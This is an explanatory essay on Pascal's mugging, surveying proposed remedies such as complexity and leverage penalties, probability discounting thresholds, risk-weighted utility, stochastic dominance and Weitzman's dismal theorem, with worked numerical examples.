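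The same discussion describes a reformed mugger, who charges nothing and offers any amount you ask for. Under the first rule used by Hiller and Hasan's Pascal, a larger request is always slightly better, so there is no best request. Under his second rule, Pascal should ask for eight days.

Whether a prior succeeds also depends on the utility function. Expected utility converges under the 1/n² prior if Pascal's utility is the square root of his days, but diverges even under the 1/n³ prior if his utility is the square of his days. Menger's trick of raising the prizes defeats any prior that gives some credence to infinitely many different payoffs, unless utility is bounded, in which case expected utility always converges. An analyst who claims that a prior is safe must therefore say which utility functions it is safe for.

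### Large numbers with short descriptions

Solomonoff induction, the best-known general rule for setting priors, does not meet the condition. It gives a hypothesis a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ if the shortest program that generates it is k bits long, so twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable. But 3^^^^3, in Knuth's notation, takes few bits to describe. Suppose a full description of the stranger's powers and motives takes 1,000 bits, and the number takes 50 more. The probability is then about 10⁻³¹⁶, and the stranger can add another arrow to the number with only a few more bits.

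Only some large numbers cause this trouble. Yudkowsky (2013) says in *Pascal's Muggle* that he would assign a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁸ to a random person having such powers, which is low enough to deal with Bostrom's mugger. A promise of 10¹⁰⁰ lives might also fail, because about 332 bits of complexity are enough to offset it and a realistic description of the mugger's world probably needs more. The problem begins with numbers such as a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, because offsetting a googolplex would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits and describing it takes far fewer.

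Yudkowsky had considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. This would stop the mugger, but in his 2007 post he asked whether we should then believe that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop would need less memory than real galaxies.

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician, proved that the trouble is general. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, models the world as an unknown function that turns whole numbers into whole numbers. The agent knows the outputs for finitely many inputs and wants to know the expected utility of trying a new one. There are three assumptions:

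- The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that fits what she has observed.
- A computer can calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities from the function's position in a list of all programs.
- Her utility for outputs is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded function that a computer can calculate.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every untried input fails to converge. The proof uses a sequence B(n), the largest output that any of the first n programs on the list produces for the new input. No computer can calculate this sequence, and it exceeds every computable sequence infinitely often. For each record output, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits all the observations and gives the agent a utility whose absolute value is at least as large as the record. A computer can calculate a positive lower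 bound on that hypothesis's probability. The record exceeds 1 divided by this bound infinitely often, so infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum have an absolute value of at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

A harsher penalty on complexity doesn't help if a computer can calculate it from a program's place in the list, so even a prior that gave the nth program a probability of 1/3^^^n would fail. The theorem doesn't necessarily apply to a penalty that depends on the payoff itself, because no general procedure can compute from a program's text how large its output will be.

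De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility is unbounded above in a way that a computer can detect, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, because it is like caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family itself. The assumption fits Pascal, who wants to experience happy days, better than Yudkowsky's victim, who worries about people she will never see.

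De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this result. The agent could care about more than her perceptions, in which case the theorem no longer applies, although a similar one might. She could have a utility function that no computer can calculate, since some of these are unbounded and still have finite expectations. She could rule out some computable hypotheses. Or she could have a bounded utility function, which he thinks may be the simplest approach. The theorem doesn't imply that she should pay a mugger, because neither paying nor keeping her wallet has a well-defined expected utility.

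### A funnel of outcomes

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo illustrates the problem of tiny probabilities of vast utilities with a diagram. Each possible outcome of an action is a star, whose height shows how good or bad the outcome is. The further right the star lies, the less probable the outcome. Ordinary outcomes are at the left, close to the horizontal axis. If utilities grow faster than probabilities shrink, the stars further right spread out above and below the axis in a funnel. If utility is bounded, the spread eventually stops mattering and the diagram looks more like a bullet.

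His example is a donation to buy malaria nets. Most likely, the nets save about one life or do nothing. Further right, where outcomes are less likely, a child saved by the nets might cure cancer. Further still, a visitor from another dimension might rescue or kill an unimaginable number of people. The table gives invented figures for an action with this kind of profile.

| Probability | Utility | Contribution | Running total |
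|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁵ | About 10⁵ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | −10³⁰ | −10¹⁰ | About −10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 10¹⁵ | About 10¹⁵ |

Each new outcome makes the earlier ones negligible, and each of the last two also reverses the verdict. If we ignore outcomes below some minimum probability, the total is finite, but outcomes just above the cutoff determine almost all of it. The same problem can arise without the mugger, because every available action might have a funnel.

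### Hanson's penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty that depends on the payoff. If a googolplex people exist, very few of them can be able to decide the fate of all the others. Your prior probability of being one of those few should therefore be roughly one in a googolplex. In general, the probability that you can settle the fate of N people should be at most a small multiple of 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

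The penalty is better motivated than the rules that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal makes up, since it follows from counting how many people could occupy such a position. How it applies to Pascal himself is less obvious, because the mugger promises him extra days for only one person. Yudkowsky suggests that the reasoning would also work for points in a network of causes and effects. In that case, very few days in a life of 10¹⁸ days could determine whether all the others happen. If Pascal lowers his credence by a further factor of 10¹⁸ for this reason, the promise is worth only about 10⁻¹⁶ of a day.

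Yudkowsky's main objection is that the penalty can prevent even strong evidence from changing your mind. He imagines a mugger who promises to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, then tears open the sky to reveal himself at the controls of the simulation. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, you would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. A century of eyesight, at about a million bits a second, provides about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits of data. You would have to keep believing that he was lying, because it would always be more likely that you had hallucinated the whole experience than that he was telling the truth.

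The same rule would affect science. In Yudkowsky's second example, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. People alive today would then have enormous leverage, because they might prevent this by destroying themselves. Her colleague rejects the equations solely because they imply this leverage.

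Yudkowsky gives a partial reply. Suppose the mugger promises to save 3^^^3 people, your prior is 1 in 3^^^3, and the torn sky is a billion times likelier if he is telling the truth. Your credence rises to only 10⁹/3^^^3, but the expected number of lives you save is now a billion, so you hand over the five dollars. You would do the same if he had promised 3^^^4 lives, because your response depends on the strength of the evidence. This justifies paying but doesn't fix your beliefs, since you would still be practically certain that he was lying. Likewise, the physicist's colleague would still have to call the equations false, even if he acted as though they mattered.

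Ordinary evidence can overcome the penalty when the numbers are only astronomically large. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that about 10¹¹ humans have been in a position to affect it. The prior probability of being one of them is then roughly 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that prior, and looking around a room supplies far more.

He also thinks a penalty of exactly 1/N is too weak on its own. A promise to save 3^^^3 people for five dollars would be worth one life on average. You could bargain the mugger down to a penny for a five-hundredth as many people, and that promise would also be worth one life. The possibilities of saving 3^^^3 people, 3^^^3 + 1 people and so on would each contribute one life too, so the sum would diverge. He therefore combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for complexity. Each hypothesis then contributes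 about 2⁻ᵏ lives, where k is its length in bits, and the total is finite.

The mugger also asks whether you would take him seriously if the sky tore open. If you would, he argues, your present credence can't be as low as 1 in 3^^^3, because no evidence you could gather in a lifetime would raise it far enough. Yudkowsky answers that he would change his mind if he saw such evidence, because it would show that he had misjudged the prior, but that he doesn't have to change it just because someone asks him to imagine the evidence. He admits that this is logically incoherent, but defends it as a reasonable policy for someone with limited computing power. The policy may be reasonable, but it makes 1 in 3^^^3 a provisional figure that he would abandon if the sky did tear open, and the argument for keeping the five dollars depends on that figure.

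### Karnofsky's adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, criticises people who choose charities with explicit expected-value formulas. He proposes treating the result of such a calculation as one noisy measurement and combining it with a prior about how good options of that kind usually are.

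If the prior and the measurement error are both normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the measured value, each weighted in proportion to 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Suppose Pascal thinks offers from strangers are worth 0 days on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A friend's well-documented offer seems to be worth 3 days, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The measured value gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, so the adjusted value is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 days.

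The mugger's offer seems to be worth 100 days, but nobody could estimate a probability like 10⁻¹⁶ accurately. If the error in that value is also 100 days, the calculation gets a weight of about 1 in 10,000, and the adjusted value is 0.01 of a day. If the mugger promises a thousand times as much and the error grows in proportion, the adjusted value falls to 0.00001 of a day, so raising the promise makes the offer worth less.

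This attractive result depends on the normal distribution's very thin tails. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives an offer worth at least 100 days a probability of less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so Pascal would have all but ruled out the mugger's claim before making any adjustment.

Suppose instead that every offer is worth at least 0.01 of a day, and the probability that it is worth more than v days is 0.01/v. This prior has a much fatter tail. With the same errors, the adjusted value is about 0.11 of a day for an estimate of 100 days and 0.18 for an estimate of 100,000. The adjusted value now rises with the estimate, though very slowly, and an estimate of about 3 × 10⁴⁰ days would be enough for Pascal to hand over his wallet. The adjustment protects well against ordinary overconfidence, but whether it protects against vast payoffs depends on the tail of the prior, where Pascal has the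 least experience to guide him.

### When the offer is evidence against the mugger

Hiller and Hasan reject the claim by Bostrom's mugger that his word must count at least a little in his favour. By Bayes' theorem, his offer raises the probability that he has vast powers only if someone with those powers would be more likely to make it than someone without them. A being who could grant a quadrillion days of life would have little use for ten livres, and so would have little reason to make the offer.

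Suppose Pascal starts with a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ that the man in front of him has such powers. He thinks that one in a million ordinary people would try this trick, but only one in a billion beings with such powers would make the offer. Hearing the offer then lowers his credence by a factor of a thousand, to 10⁻¹⁸. If the man had first torn open the sky, Pascal's credence would rise instead, because ordinary people can't do that.

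The size of the promise can also be evidence of whether the mugger is lying. Liars can easily name any number, so if very large promises are more common among liars than among honest benefactors, each increase makes the mugger less credible. Before the promise, Pascal could therefore have a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that the mugger has unlimited powers, and a much lower one afterwards. But the ratio of honest benefactors to liars among people who make such a promise may not fall as fast as the promise grows, because someone with unlimited power has no particular reason to promise less.

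### Possibilities that cancel

Hiller and Hasan give their own answer through a mysterious stranger, who asks what might happen if Pascal refuses. One of the mugger's colleagues might reward him with 1,000 quadrillion days because he refused. Both this reward and the original offer are outlandish. The mugger has drawn attention to one remote possibility and left its counterparts out of the calculation. The argument resembles the "many gods" objection to Pascal's Wager, that some other god might reward the people whom the first one punishes.

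The stranger pairs each remote outcome of paying with an equally probable and equally good remote outcome of refusing, and removes both. He doesn't advise Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. When Pascal has evidence that an outcome is more likely under one option, no such pair exists. For instance, stepping back from the mugger makes Pascal less likely to end up unconscious, and he should count that risk no matter how finely someone divides it into moments.

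The pairing has to be very exact. Suppose the probability of 10¹⁸ days is 10⁻¹⁶ if Pascal pays and 1% lower if he refuses. The difference is 10⁻¹⁸, which is worth one happy day, the same as the wallet. For a prize of 10³⁰ days, the two probabilities would have to match to within one part in 10¹⁴. For 3^^^^3 days, no accuracy a person could justify would be enough. Yudkowsky adds that even if saving and killing 3^^^3 people were equally probable beforehand, hearing the mugger say "save" would almost certainly make one more probable than the other.

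Hiller and Hasan reply that, from Pascal's own position, he has no reason to give either set of possibilities a higher total value. They concede that if he had such a reason, maybe he should take the offer. But lacking a reason to favour either side is different from judging the two sides exactly equal. If Pascal's credences are too vague to compare the sides this precisely, the difference could favour paying or refusing by a huge amount, and the value of his wallet is too small to decide between them. He would then have no preference, just as he had none with a set of utility functions.

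Pairing outcomes is also ambiguous when the sums diverge. Suppose paying and refusing each have infinitely many remote outcomes, and each outcome adds one day to the expected total. If Pascal matches the first outcome of paying with the first of refusing, the second with the second, and so on, everything cancels. If he instead matches the second outcome of paying with the first of refusing, the third with the second, and so on, the first outcome of paying is left over, which favours paying by one day. Both methods pair off every outcome of refusing, so he needs a reason to prefer one of them.

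Cancelling is most convincing when Pascal has no evidence about which way his choice would affect the outcome. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) describes a case where he has some. The mugger is in a present-day pub and wants a pint. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how an everyday act might, with a minuscule probability, affect humanity. Hiller and Hasan think at least some of these risks have symmetrical counterparts, but they accept that their argument works only for those that do. They also accept that driving a car is slightly more likely to worsen the climate than to improve it, and that Pascal should count the difference.

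## Rules that limit the weight of tiny probabilities

Suppose Pascal's utility is linear in happy days and his credence in the mugger's promise is 10⁻¹⁶. He can still keep his wallet if he rejects the rule of multiplying utility by probability. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that he should. In cases like this one, he says, people who follow the rule will "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door". On this diagnosis, the utility function isn't the problem, and we may not even need to know it, because how good an outcome would be doesn't matter if its probability is too small to count.

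### Treating small probabilities as zero

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who posed the St Petersburg problem, suggested in 1714 that we should neglect cases with a very small probability, however much they add to the expectation. Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) describes the simplest version, naive discounting. Under this rule, a person picks a probability threshold, assumes that no outcome below it will happen, and maximises expected utility over the remaining outcomes.

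Kosonen reports three thresholds that people have proposed. The last column shows how much the St Petersburg game would be worth under each threshold to someone who values every dollar equally.

| Proposer | Threshold | Basis | St Petersburg game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances that men of 47 and 37 die within a day | $17 |
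| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Personal judgement, within reason | $50 |

Buffon and Condorcet both looked for a risk small enough that sensible people ignore it. Monton doesn't think one threshold for ignoring small probabilities is right for everybody. His own is a little higher than the chance of flipping fifty-one heads in a row.

All three thresholds are high enough for Pascal to ignore Bostrom's mugger, but Monton's is only five times Pascal's credence of 1 in 10 quadrillion. If Pascal's credence had been 1 in a quadrillion, the promise would have counted in full, with an expected value of 1,000 happy days. So naive discounting removes the need for a precise utility function only for probabilities below the threshold.

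As Beckstead and Thomas point out, no threshold excludes all and only the objectionable gambles. If the dying woman has linear utility and uses Monton's threshold, she accepts the devil's first 35,214 trades, which leave her with about a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of surviving. She then refuses to give up another 0.1% of that chance, however many extra years the devil offers, which makes her timid. Kosonen says a vague threshold might make this sudden change somewhat easier to accept, but the woman would still have traded away nearly all her chance of another year.

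A higher threshold would stop her earlier, but it would also dismiss risks that people sensibly take seriously. The forum post *most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that we routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks, which Buffon and Condorcet would both have us ignore. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, a recent LessWrong post, criticizes how little people have said about which thresholds are principled. The first option it considers is to have no threshold, on the view that there are no Pascal's muggings, "only bad bets".

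### Dividing outcomes more finely

Under naive discounting, whether to ignore a risk can depend on how finely time is divided, which is a deeper problem than the choice of threshold. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging gives the example of an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century, which is the same as a risk of about 1 in 5 billion per minute. Someone who ignores anything less probable than 1 in a billion should take precautions if she considers the century as a whole, but should ignore the danger in every minute if she considers its 53 million minutes separately. Monton's threshold has the same problem with shorter intervals, since the risk in any tenth of a millisecond is about 1 in 3 quadrillion, which is below it.

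The same thing happens with Pascal's own figures. His credence in the mugger's powers alone, 1 in a quadrillion, is above Monton's threshold, but his credence in the whole promise is below it. If Pascal ignores improbable outcomes, he ignores the promised days. He could instead ignore improbable states of the world, which Kosonen calls state discounting. If he does this and treats "the mugger has powers" as one state, he must keep that state in his calculation. The days are then worth 100 Utils again, and he hands over his wallet.

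One possible repair, which Kosonen mentions, is to count outcomes as the same if they have the same utility. This stops people from dividing an outcome by adding irrelevant details, but it doesn't help when the details slightly change the utility. If a catastrophe happens a minute later, everyone lives a minute longer, so the catastrophe has a different utility for each minute in which it could happen. Similarly, a free lottery could have 10 quadrillion equally likely prizes, each a different length between one and two happy days. Each prize's probability would be below Monton's threshold, although Pascal would be certain to gain at least one happy day. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, concludes that any rule for ignoring improbable states must depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

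Naive discounting also treats a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize as no better than nothing. A version called lexical discounting uses the ignored outcomes to break ties, so Pascal would accept the ticket. According to Kosonen, this version still selects dominated options in more complicated cases.

### Ignoring only the extremes

Tail discounting avoids these problems because it applies to all of an option's outcomes together. We rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore the very worst and the very best, up to a fixed small probability at each end. The century's possible catastrophes are all near the bad end, and their probabilities add up to 1 in 100, so dividing the century into minutes does not make us ignore them all. The lottery with 10 quadrillion prizes also keeps almost all its value, because we ignore only a small fraction of the prizes at each end.

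The rule also excludes the offer in Bostrom's example. The promised days are the best outcome of paying but are far too improbable to count, so Pascal keeps his wallet. He only has to rank the outcomes to find the tails. He needs precise utilities only for the outcomes that remain, which here are keeping the wallet and losing it.

Kosonen mainly objects that tail discounting violates the independence axiom, and that someone can exploit this. Suppose a priest will tell Pascal tonight whether the mugger keeps his word. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the mugger does, whether or not the mugger has magical powers. If the priest says yes, Pascal's credence in the promise rises to 1 in a quadrillion. That is above Monton's threshold, so Pascal will pay.

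This afternoon, however, he considers only the 1 in 10 chance of losing his wallet, because he ignores the 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a prize. He would therefore pay a friend half a livre to lock up the wallet overnight, although he could keep it for nothing by refusing the mugger. Kosonen considers several solutions, including resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even when one would now prefer to abandon it. She finds the same weakness in a rule to disregard whatever one knows to be false. Pascal may know this afternoon that the mugger won't deliver, but he could lose that knowledge after hearing the priest's report.

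Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore, including tail discounting, either still gives fanatical verdicts or leads to cyclic preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context still leaves one of these problems.

Ignoring tiny probabilities also causes trouble when many people are involved. In one of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys the excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, so the shot seems better for each of them, but it will probably injure somebody. In another case, each of many defence systems has only a tiny chance of stopping an approaching asteroid. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody tries, although together they would almost certainly succeed. These are strong objections to a threshold like Buffon's. With Monton's,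 it would take more than a quadrillion people or defence systems for the ignored chances to add up to near certainty.

### A lifetime of decisions

Kaj Sotala tries to derive the threshold from the reason for using expected utility. In his LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, he says that expected value is a sensible guide to a single deal because a person who accepts many such deals will gain about that much per deal on average. This assumes that she can make enough deals for her average gain to get close to the expected value. If someone accepted Bostrom's offer once a second for sixty years, she would give up 1.9 billion wallets and have about a 1 in 5 million chance of ever receiving the prize.

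Sotala therefore suggests multiplying the probability of a payoff by the number of such deals that a person could make in her life, and ignoring the payoff if the result is less than 1. He compares three actions in a life that lasts 1,000 units of time:

- Action A takes 1 unit, has an expected utility of 2 and succeeds one time in three. Over a lifetime it succeeds about 333 times and is worth 2,000.
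- Action B takes 3 units and has an unimaginably large expected utility, but succeeds only once in 100 trillion attempts. Over a lifetime we should expect about 3 × 10⁻¹² successes, so B counts for nothing.
- Action C takes 5 units, has an expected utility of 20 and succeeds one time in a hundred. Over a lifetime it succeeds about twice and is worth 4,000, so it is the best choice.

Under the rule, Pascal should keep his wallet, and he can reach this conclusion without knowing what 10¹⁸ days are worth. He still needs utilities to choose between actions like A and C.

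Sotala recognises that a cutoff of one expected success is too high, because many people will never have a car crash in which a seat belt saves them. He allows a lower cutoff but says he doesn't know how to choose it. A commenter replies that choosing a lower number just to avoid the mugging would be defining the problem away. The commenter also describes a person whose diet raises her risk of each of a million diseases by one in a million. If she applied a cutoff to each disease separately, she would ignore them all, even though she can expect to catch one. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* avoids this kind of mistake by judging seat belts as a policy for a lifetime of driving instead of one trip at a time. That seems right, but it requires deciding which risks belong to one policy.

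Other commenters object to the cutoff. A terrible event that happens every 79.99 years would dominate an eighty-year life, while one that happens every 80.01 years would count for nothing. One commenter considered phasing the weight in gradually, but realised that a bad enough event would still dominate as soon as it had any weight. Another proposes an inverse lottery for 10,000 people, in which 9,999 receive $1 and the other pays $20,000. People who ignore the small chance of losing will play, and the organiser will make $10,001.

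It is also unclear, as Sotala notes, whether we should consider the decisions made over one person's lifetime or those of the whole species. If 8 billion people each accepted Bostrom's offer once a second for sixty years, and their chances were independent, we should expect about 1,500 successes. If we counted everyone's decisions, we would therefore have to include the promise in the calculation again.

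The argument Sotala starts from is weaker than it looks. It relies on the law of large numbers, according to which the average gain from a repeated gamble will almost certainly be close to its expected value if the series is long enough. But at one deal a second, Pascal would need about 317 million years to expect a single success with the mugger. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) reports a general consensus that arguments of this kind fail, partly because nobody faces an infinite series of choices.

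Kosonen adds a case in which Satan offers Pascal a gamble every fifty years for a billion years. Each time Pascal loses, everyone on Earth suffers terribly until the next offer. The chance of ever winning is 1 in a googolplex, but the prize is a thousand googolplex happy planets. Accepting maximises expected utility every time, yet refusing is almost certain to be the better policy in the long run. So if we should follow whichever policy will almost certainly turn out best, we should not always maximise expected utility.

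Some writers still defend maximizing expected value in moral decisions. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value if they considered a larger series of decisions. This is persuasive when the series is long compared with the odds, as it might be for a charity that funds hundreds of projects. But even someone who isn't unusually cautious could prefer to refuse the mugger 1.9 billion times. kuhanj's *Humanizing Expected Value* (2025) defends risk neutrality about doing good and sets Pascal's mugging aside on the grounds that such problems often get too much weight. Most charitable decisions may well be ordinary enough to justify setting it aside, but Pascal's decision about the mugger is not.

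### Weights that depend on the risk

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility replaces the cutoff with a gradual adjustment. We start with the utility of an option's worst outcome. We then add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For an option with two outcomes, this gives

u(worst) + r(p) × (u(best) − u(worst)),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is the person's risk function. The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance gets a weight of only a quarter, so she is cautious even when her utility is linear.

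Squaring the probability is more than enough to make Pascal refuse Bostrom's offer. If his risk function is a power of p, he should refuse when he gives an even chance a weight below about 0.46, but pay when the weight is 0.47. It is hard to believe that anyone's attitude to risk is definite enough to distinguish these weights.

The rule therefore needs a precise utility function and a risk function r that is precise at probabilities nobody has tested. If utility is unbounded, a large enough promised payoff still determines the choice unless r is exactly zero for small enough probabilities. Setting r to zero there is another form of discounting, and Barrington lists Buchak's work among the proposals that endorse it.

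### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney starts from stochastic dominance, a principle that hardly anyone rejects. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every payoff level, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, even though the first does better on heads, because both have an even chance of paying at least $1 and only the second can pay $2.

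Most theories of rational choice forbid dominated options. Tarsney proposes forbidding only those. By itself this rule is extremely permissive. It lets someone choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first option is slightly more likely to save at least one person. One option dominates another exactly when it has a higher expected utility under every utility function that rises with the payoff. The rule therefore forbids an option only when all of these functions rank some other option above it, and they form a much larger set than Pascal's set of limited-growth functions.

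Tarsney found that the rule becomes much stricter when people are uncertain about what they will have apart from the gamble. Suppose Pascal cares about his lifetime total of happy days minus miserable days. Without the gamble, one total is most likely, and the probability falls by 0.1% with each day above or below it. He is then 95% sure that his total will be within about 3,000 days of the most likely one.

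He can pay one day for a probability p of winning V days. Choose any target for his lifetime total. Paying makes him miss the target if he loses and would otherwise have hit it exactly. It makes him reach the target if he wins and would otherwise have fallen short by no more than V − 1 days. The hardest targets are those below his most likely total, because there each larger shortfall is 0.1% less probable than the one before. Paying improves his chance of reaching every target if

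p × (1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999^(V−1)) > 1.

If we replaced 0.999 with 1, the sum would equal V and the condition would be pV > 1, the ordinary expected value rule. The two rules nearly agree for small prizes. But the sum never exceeds 1,000, so no prize can make paying compulsory unless its probability is above 0.1%.

| Prize, at a price of one day | Expected value favours paying if p is above | Dominance requires paying if p is above |
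|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 50% | 50.03% |
| 10 days | 10% | 10.05% |
| 1,000 days | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 10⁶ days | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 10¹⁸ days | 10⁻¹⁶% | 0.1% |

Tarsney's example is a choice between doing nothing and an action with a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. The agent is 95% sure that the background total is within 500 lives of its central value. Acting has the higher expected value if p is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above 25.2%. If the action might instead save 2,000 lives, the thresholds are 0.025% and 0.3%, so the second is twelve times the first.

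The result depends on several conditions. Payoffs from the gamble must add to the background total, and that total must be independent of both the choice and the gamble's result. Its distribution must also have large tails, meaning there is a limit to how much less probable one total can be than its neighbour. A normal distribution does not qualify because the ratio between neighbouring probabilities grows without limit far from the centre. Finally, the uncertainty must be wide compared with the stakes. If each step made Pascal's total 50% less probable instead of 0.1%, he could refuse to stake one day on a 60% chance of winning two.

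Tarsney thinks that anyone who cares about the total value in the world should meet these conditions. We don't know how large the universe is, and he shows that one reasonable prior for its size has much heavier tails than the conditions require. He also argues that a person who gives any credence to a large-tailed distribution has a large-tailed distribution overall, because that distribution dominates the average far from the centre.

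Bostrom's Pascal cares about his own happy days. Dominance doesn't require him to pay, because a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is far too low, but it doesn't forbid him to pay either, because paying has the higher expected number of days. Dominance would require payment only if his uncertainty were on a scale of about 10¹⁶ days, which is absurd for one man's life.

But the same scale is modest for someone who cares equally about everybody, because 10¹⁶ days is only about 330 billion lifetimes. Tarsney puts our uncertainty about the value of the universe at at least about a billion lives and thinks it should be much greater. If it is greater than a few hundred billion lives, an impartial Pascal must hand over his wallet. Tarsney accepts such verdicts. He thinks that if dominance requires a gamble that looks Pascalian, we have found a better argument for taking it than we had before. An impartial Pascal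 could still question whether the conditions hold. His background total might depend on whether the mugger is telling the truth, because a universe with beings who can create quadrillions of happy days may well contain far more value than one without them.

Stochastic dominance requires less of a utility function than any of the other rules. Pascal has to be able to rank overall outcomes, and Tarsney's result also needs a scale on which the gamble's payoff and the background can be added, but Pascal doesn't have to say where his utility levels off. However, the rule leaves many choices open, and *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) calls it absurd to say that neither option is better whenever neither dominates. It recommends dominance as a backup for cases in which expected values fail. Under that proposal, a Pascal with linear utility must pay, because the expected value of Bostrom's offer is well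 defined.

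## Testing whether the verdict depends on the specification

Suppose an analyst has settled what the mugger's number counts, chosen a utility function or a set of them, fixed the probabilities and picked a decision rule. She now has a verdict but doesn't know how much it depends on those choices. To find out, she should list every assumption, vary each within the range an informed person could defend, and look for the value at which a different option becomes best.

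The verdict is stable if the same option is best throughout those ranges, and conditional if the best option changes within them. It is undefined if the calculation gives no finite comparison between the options, usually because an expected utility doesn't converge.

The verdict on Bostrom's mugger depends on Pascal's credence and utility function. With linear utility, it flips at a credence of 10⁻¹⁸. With Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and the limited-growth function, it flips when B is about 10¹⁶ days. People could defend figures on either side of both thresholds. We also have to vary the assumptions together, because changes that leave the verdict intact separately can reverse it in combination. If we keep linear utility and lower Pascal's credence to 10⁻¹⁷, the promise is worth 10 days. If we keep his credence and use the limited-growth function with B at 5 × 10¹⁶ days, it is worth 5. Pascal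 pays in both cases. If we make both changes, the promise is worth half a day and he keeps his wallet.

The economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, sorts problems in a similar way. A planner who prepares only for earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance bans building within 100 metres of a fault. She then repeats the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance hardly changes, rare earthquakes are irrelevant to her decision. If it changes but settles down, they matter, and she needs to know how probable they are. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best distance. Moving the cutoff is a quick way to detect an undefined verdict.

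### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Nordhaus was responding to a theorem in Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Weitzman guessed that doubling the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere would eventually bring a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and his theorem is about how such uncertainty affects an expected utility calculation.

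The theorem is easiest to follow with a utility function that economists use constantly:

u(c) = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption and η measures relative risk aversion, which is caution about gambles over a percentage of what one has. Because η is the same for rich and poor, the function has constant relative risk aversion. If η is 2, utility is −1/c. Someone with this function would refuse a gamble with an even chance of losing half her consumption, however much she might win otherwise. Her utility can never rise above zero, which limits how far a mugger could tempt her with promises of wealth, but it has no lower limit, so he could still frighten her with threats of ruin.

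The other ingredient is a fat tail. Weitzman calls a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially.

With η at 2, the argument runs as follows:

1. Call today's consumption 1 and future consumption C, and let y be the natural logarithm of C. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is 1/C², or e^(−2y). It explodes as C approaches zero and y falls towards minus infinity.
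2. Suppose y has a normal distribution with a known standard deviation s. Its probability density shrinks like e^(−y²/2s²), which eventually outpaces the growth of e^(−2y). Expected marginal utility is therefore finite.
3. In practice nobody knows s. We have to estimate it from a limited number of observations and average over the values it might have. The average of all those normal curves is a Student t-distribution, whose density shrinks only like a power of y.
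4. An exponential always outgrows a power in the end. If the density shrinks with the tenth power of y, then going from y = −50 to y = −100 divides it by about 1,000 and multiplies marginal utility by about 10⁴³. Expected marginal utility is therefore infinite.
5. Utility itself is −1/C, or −e^(−y), which also grows exponentially in size. Expected utility is therefore minus infinity.

More data do not help, because the tail still follows a power law after any finite number of observations. Under mild conditions, Weitzman proves the result about marginal utility for any underlying distribution with an unknown scale and any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number. Taken literally, the result means that society should give up almost anything today for a small but certain addition to future consumption.

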